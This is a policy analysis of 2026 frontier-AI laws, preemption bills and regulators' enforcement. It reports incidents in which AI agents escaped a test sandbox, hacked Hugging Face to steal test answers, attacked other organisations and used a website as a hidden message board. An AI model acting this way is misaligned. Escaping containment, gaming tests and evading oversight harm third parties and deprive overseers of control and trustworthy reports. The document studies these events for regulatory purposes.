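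President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 could not cancel state laws by itself, so it relied on lawsuits, conditions on federal grants and a request for legislation. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the request for a bill to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy. The order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and named no frontier statute. But it directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

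The White House's framework for Congress put frontier statutes in a worse position. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would not let states regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could keep generally applicable laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. A frontier statute is almost by definition a law on development. Colorado's replacement law is less exposed because it concerns how employers and lenders use software, but it still applies specifically to automated decisions, and the framework also opposes state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

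The administration has already opposed a frontier bill from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House, proposed HB 286, which had the same compute threshold as SB 53 and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required them to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

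Utah is the best evidence so far on whether a Republican legislature would pass a frontier-only statute. Some Republicans there were clearly willing to pass one, but the White House's opposition seems to have mattered more. The bill did Fiefia little harm with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It is a broad bill with a frontier section. The rest deals with fraud, cybersecurity, research funding and research on AI's effect on jobs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. For example, employers planning a mass layoff would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor.

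The frontier section copies much of SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold, the published framework and the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It adds an outside check that no state requires, in which a licensed "independent verification organization" would examine twice a year whether a large developer had followed its framework and whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these organisations. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and lets it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

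In return, states would lose the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) exempts generally applicable laws and rules on activities that occur "upon or after" a model's deployment. Unless Congress renewed them, the override and the audits, which are the strongest federal duty, would both end after three years, and states would regain their powers.

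The effect on SB 53 is hard to work out. Suppose Oakhurst, the hypothetical company with $40 billion in revenue, tests a model in October, releases it in November, and learns in December that the model escaped control and injured someone.

- The draft's definition of development includes deciding before release whether a model meets safety thresholds. California could therefore no longer enforce the parts of Oakhurst's framework that apply in October.
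- Oakhurst publishes its transparency report on the day of release, which is arguably an activity "upon" deployment. California could argue that this duty survives.
- The December incident happened after deployment, so the same argument would save the duty to report it.

Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The office also listed a California law on summaries of training data, and part of another on watermarks, among the laws the draft would preempt. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where the line between development and deployment falls, and Oakhurst would have good reason to take that question to court.

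Colorado's replacement law would more clearly stand, because an employer that explains a refusal to a job applicant is using already-deployed software.

Most of the criticism concerned the override. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter warning that the technology industry would "weaponize" the clause in court. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but advised against passing it as written and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The White House had been sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

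### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced only the frontier part of the draft, as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. It partly met both of LawAI's requests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, measured over the previous 36 months. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
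| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | A licensed verifier assesses whether safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The spending test is close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Pellin, the invented start-up with $200 million in revenue, would count as large here once it had spent $1 billion.

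The bill is stricter than any of the state laws in several ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer choose a meaninglessly high threshold and still comply. Companies would have to report a theft of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, which would close the most serious gap in SB 53. Safeguards would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is vague, and a company with a very profitable model would probably find it easy to dispute, but it requires an outsider to judge the risk itself.

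The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds. Short of such an emergency, the bill seems to have no penalty for a developer that does nothing to address a verifier's criticisms.

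The override would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A court could read "new" as sparing laws already on the books. The sponsors evidently meant to cover existing laws too, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

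On the sponsors' reading, California would lose SB 53's requirements for frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries. It would probably keep the whistleblower rules, since protecting employees from dismissal falls outside the three subjects and the bill has no whistleblower section. California's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For most purposes, a stronger federal law would replace California's statute, and the state could help enforce that law but not amend it.

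The override would not affect Colorado's replacement law, because its notices and appeals have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Connecticut's frontier rules would mostly survive too, but only because they are about whistleblowers. The override applies by subject, so putting frontier duties in a broad state law would not protect them. If Connecticut had included a duty to publish a safety framework, Congress could override that duty and leave the sections on hiring and chatbots in place.

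Oddly, the clause would block the light duties states have enacted while leaving room for heavier ones that governors rejected. For example, it would not block a rule against releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one Governor Hochul removed from the RAISE Act, because such a rule does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A company could still argue in court that the rule conflicted with the federal scheme.

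The other concerns models below the compute threshold. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it, which looks badly out of date after Kaplan's report that most 2026 Claude models took less compute. Varga, the hypothetical retailer with a dangerous model trained on 4 × 10^25 operations, would have no federal duties. Yet the ban on state incident-reporting rules covers incidents involving any "AI model", so California could not require Varga to report them either. California might still be able to demand a safety framework, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and Varga's model is not one. Congress could fix this drafting mistake in a line, either by allowing the threshold to fall or by limiting the whole override to models the federal duties cover.

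The narrower clause won over some critics, including Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June override but now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Rep. Jay Obernolte still presents the bill as a way to stop a patchwork of state rules, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

### The Senate talks

In September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters had obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic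 risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

These terms are closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to anything a state has enacted. The main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell which ones. SB 53 would presumably be among them because the bill covers the same developers. The bill's effect on Colorado's law would depend on whether the senators limited the override to catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act does, or revived something like the 2025 moratorium.

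| Proposal | Kind | Frontier duties | Effect on SB 53 | Effect on Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Override alone | None | Would have blocked a law of this type for ten years | Would have blocked a law of this type for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Broad | Framework, incident reports, licensed audits | Blocks rules on steps before release for three years; the rest is disputable | None |
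| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier-only | As above, plus minimum standards and emergency orders | Blocks nearly everything except whistleblower rules | None |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Frontier-only, as reported | Duty of care; power to block releases | Probably blocks it | Unknown |

The 2025 moratorium offered states nothing in exchange for their laws, and it lost by 98 votes. Each of the 2026 proposals would replace state duties with federal ones. A frontier statute is therefore more likely than a law like Colorado's to be displaced, but its replacement may well be stronger.

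### After the November elections

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that would let state laws stand if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text later. She described the update as her own, but Obernolte is the bill's lead sponsor, so the two may not have agreed on the text.

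This would make the federal rules a floor instead of a ceiling. California could require the independent testing during training that Governor Newsom's office recommended in November, a requirement the July version would have blocked. SB 53's 15-day limit for incident reports would matter little because the federal limit is 72 hours. Companies could still dispute whether a state rule is more protective, for instance when it sets stricter deadlines but covers fewer developers.

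The change would make the bill easier for state legislators to accept but less attractive to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could face demanding federal rules and stricter ones in California. Republicans who supported the July bill mainly for its uniform standard may object for the same reason.

None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. The July bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. New York's RAISE Act and the first part of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

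## Who enforces the frontier duties, and what they have done

No regulator seems to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. Most have had little chance to, since the EU's enforcement powers were four months old, the New York and Illinois statutes had not taken effect, and South Korea had suspended its fines until around 22 January 2027. But regulators have had to respond to incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers.

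### The AI Office

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission and supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Yicai, a Chinese business news site, lists its powers by article of the AI Act:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access for that purpose.
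- Article 93 lets it order a company to correct a failing, and even to restrict or withdraw a model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a request for information from the European Commission receives another, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission can also evaluate the model or require specific measures, and it fines companies for breaking the safety duties only as a last resort.

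The largest fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Oakhurst, the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in revenue, could owe up to $1.2 billion. For Pellin, the start-up with $200 million in revenue, 3 per cent would be $6 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. Refusing a request for information is an offence in itself, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

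The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than two people for each of the 21 companies that have signed the whole Code of Practice, though many of them have no model with systemic risk. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler notes, and can bring in independent experts.

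The frontier duties have avoided a delay that affects the rest of the Act because they are supervised centrally. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. If the chapter on general-purpose models had depended on the same authorities, much of Europe might have had nobody to enforce it.

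### The Korean ministry and the American states

| Law | Enforcer | Largest penalty | Enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | AI Office | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea, Article 32 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | Fines from about 22 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services collects reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
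| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney general and the emergency management agency, with private auditors from 2028 | Fines for most duties, but not for retaliation | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Attorney general | $1,000 per violation, or a court order | 1 October 2026 |

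In CSET's translation of the Korean Act, the minister can demand documents, send officials to investigate and order a company to stop or correct a breach of Article 32. The fine applies only if the company ignores the order, and it is 30 million won (about $20,000), which Oakhurst earns in 16 seconds. The order is a stronger sanction than the fine, because a developer that defied it would risk its relations with the government more than its money.

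In California, the Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles fires, floods and earthquakes, receives incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. The attorney general can sue over violations. SB 53 doesn't let either of them demand access to a model. According to California Legislature documents, both the reports and the summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot see what the office has received.

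California has not yet published an incident summary, because the first is not due until 2027. According to the text of the code on Counsel Stack, the office must send the summary to the governor and the legislature and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

New York's office will be the only one of these state bodies that legislators created to oversee frontier developers. Because the companies pay part of its costs, it could grow with less money from the state budget. In Illinois, the people most likely to examine a developer's records will be auditors the developer chose and paid.

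Connecticut's attorney general has many other things to enforce. In September, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) described the new AI law's rules on chatbots for children and AI in employment but left out its frontier section. There was little reason to explain whistleblower rules at AI laboratories in a notice for consumers, but the choice of topics suggests where the office expects its complaints to come from.

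These regulators compete with companies for the few people who understand frontier models. The Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, by Ziosi and others, lists where its contributors went after finishing their work. One joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball joined OpenAI. Three people are a small sample, but California's office is recruiting from the same small group as the companies it oversees.

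A frontier-only statute does not necessarily create a frontier-only regulator. California and Illinois gave most of the paperwork to emergency agencies, while the EU, under its broad law, has the largest known team for evaluating models. Early critics worried that broad laws would spread scarce experts too thinly. The AI Office's first requests for information give that worry some support, because the office asked many more companies about copyright than about safety.

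### The states' record before the summer

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a breach of SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the statute when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk and released it without those safeguards. OpenAI disputed this and called the wording of its framework ambiguous.

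SB 53 was written to allow this kind of case, because it makes the company's own promise the legal standard. The attorney general has not announced any action on the accusation. The accusation also shows an advantage of California's approach over the EU's. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its framework because the framework was public, whereas under the EU's Code companies send the full document only to the AI Office.

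### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's answers.

The dates matter for the reporting deadlines. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) places the attack on 11 to 13 July. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

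The table assumes that OpenAI discovered its models' role on 21 July. If it knew earlier, the deadlines would also be earlier.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | First report due, if the law covered the incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it | To the AI Office "without undue delay"; under the Code, by 26 July |
| South Korea | Yes, with fines suspended | No binding deadline, because the 24-hour rule was only a draft |
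| California | Yes | To the Office of Emergency Services by 5 August |
| New York and Illinois | No | None; from 2027 the limit will be 72 hours |
| Connecticut | No | None; the law has no incident reports |

#### Was it reportable in California?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Because the hack didn't kill or injure anyone, only SB 53's clause on deception could have applied.

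Arnold and Llerena, who write for LawAI, divide that clause into three questions. The first is whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may have just used every means available without hiding anything. The second is whether the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. It probably did, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. The third is whether the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest to prove, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

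Whether the third test is met may be a closer call than they suggest. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these models did both. But a company deciding whether to report would prefer the narrower reading, and California's officials adopted it too.

Their more general objection is persuasive. Before a company knows whether to file a report, it has to know whether its model was deceptive and how much more dangerous the event shows the model to be, but the report is supposed to help officials establish those facts. The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard, the statute failed its first serious test, because it did not cover the year's most informative incident. Even if a report had been mandatory, it would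 have needed little more than the date and a short description.

The limits might have been different under SB 1047. The vetoed bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even without proof of deception. Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, now thinks Newsom should have signed it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Citing Politico, the article adds that none of that summer's escapes had triggered the statute.

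#### Was it reportable in the EU?

The EU sets no threshold of deaths or dollars, so the dispute there is about the research exemption. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, argues that the exemption covers this case because the test was internal and the model unreleased, and that there was therefore no clear duty to report.

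That describes only one of the models. The European Digital SME Alliance, a small business association, points out that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling in Europe. A provider of a released model with systemic risk has to report its serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This seems right, because OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the same attack if it had involved only unreleased models. OpenAI held an unreleased research model chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

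OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office. The company had little to lose by filing, because the hack was already widely known and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

#### What the regulators learned

California's officials learned the details when the public did, from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. They may have learned something earlier from OpenAI's confidential summaries of risk from internal use. The EU's AI Office also received a formal report. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from "a company blog post", Yicai reported. The formal report and his complaint are consistent if OpenAI published first and reported afterwards.

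For the first twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, the AI Office could ask the company for more information but could not require it. In 2024, a year's delay between the duties and their enforcement had seemed a reasonable courtesy to companies, and the incident fell in the last three weeks of that delay.

Authorities with no frontier law to enforce also responded. The FBI became involved, and Alabama opened an official investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). A private lawsuit asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). Hacking is already illegal, and a court can compel a company to produce records, a power that SB 53 does not give California's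 emergency office.

### The EU's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that supervision had been very cooperative before the requests.

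Virkkunen, the Commission's technology vice-president, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model and how they protect the physical infrastructure. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. These topics closely match the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Virkkunen did not name the companies and said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

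The Office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including those that had not published a summary of their training data. This may be a sensible place to begin, because missing summaries are easy to spot and the duty to publish one applies to every provider. But the Office's first use of its powers was therefore mostly about copyright, which has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

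The Commission next demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about several cyberattacks over the summer by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German wire report from early October. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office had first reviewed documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

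Uuk's newsletter of 24 November describes the questions:

- how many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested.

The last question is the most useful for preventing a catastrophe, because monitoring is one of the main protections that companies describe in their frameworks. No state official has a comparable power to ask companies this question.

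*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Wide powers and companies' own statements

On paper, the AI Office is by far the strongest of these enforcers. It is the only one that can examine a frontier model directly or have one taken off the market. In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended something similar for the state. According to the Governor's announcement, its proposals include wider incident reporting, verified procedures for shutting models down, and power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Until new legislation puts these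 in place, California's strongest sanction for an unsafe release is to fine the company for breaking its own framework.

Critics answer that the EU's powers rely on information the companies supply. The open letter from three civil society groups asked the EU to verify that information itself and urged the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. The European Digital SME Alliance complained that almost everything known about the Hugging Face intrusion came from the company responsible for it.

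The case of RubyGems, an online software registry, supports them. In September independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Office could hardly have asked about an incident that OpenAI had not told it about, and outsiders took four months to find this one.

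In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident, but The Next Web cites the Commission as confirming that it had. OpenAI may have reported it late. Nobody had shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. The AI Act defines "serious" loosely, and Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the word narrowly.

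The complaint is not entirely fair to the AI Office. The office rejected the companies' voluntary documents as inadequate, and it now has ways to hear from other people. Members of the public can file complaints, businesses that build on a model can report its provider, and workers can use a confidential whistleblower channel. Companies can also be fined for misleading answers, which should make them more careful than they would be in a blog post. In the same week as the RubyGems dispute, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, although bad publicity may have mattered as much as the law.

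A harder problem is that the powers don't fit this kind of incident well. An evaluation under Article 92 can establish what a model can do today, but not who was watching a test in May, how long the agents ran unnoticed or what the company's staff knew. An investigator needs logs, internal messages and interviews to find that out. The Office's new power to inspect premises applies only to certain AI systems, so for the models themselves it has to rely on requests for documents and information. Even the procedural rules for the AI systems were still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, asked for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

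The research exemption could narrow the powers further. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, which supports that reading. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question. If the companies won, the EU would keep strong powers over models it can buy access to but have few over unreleased models inside the laboratories.
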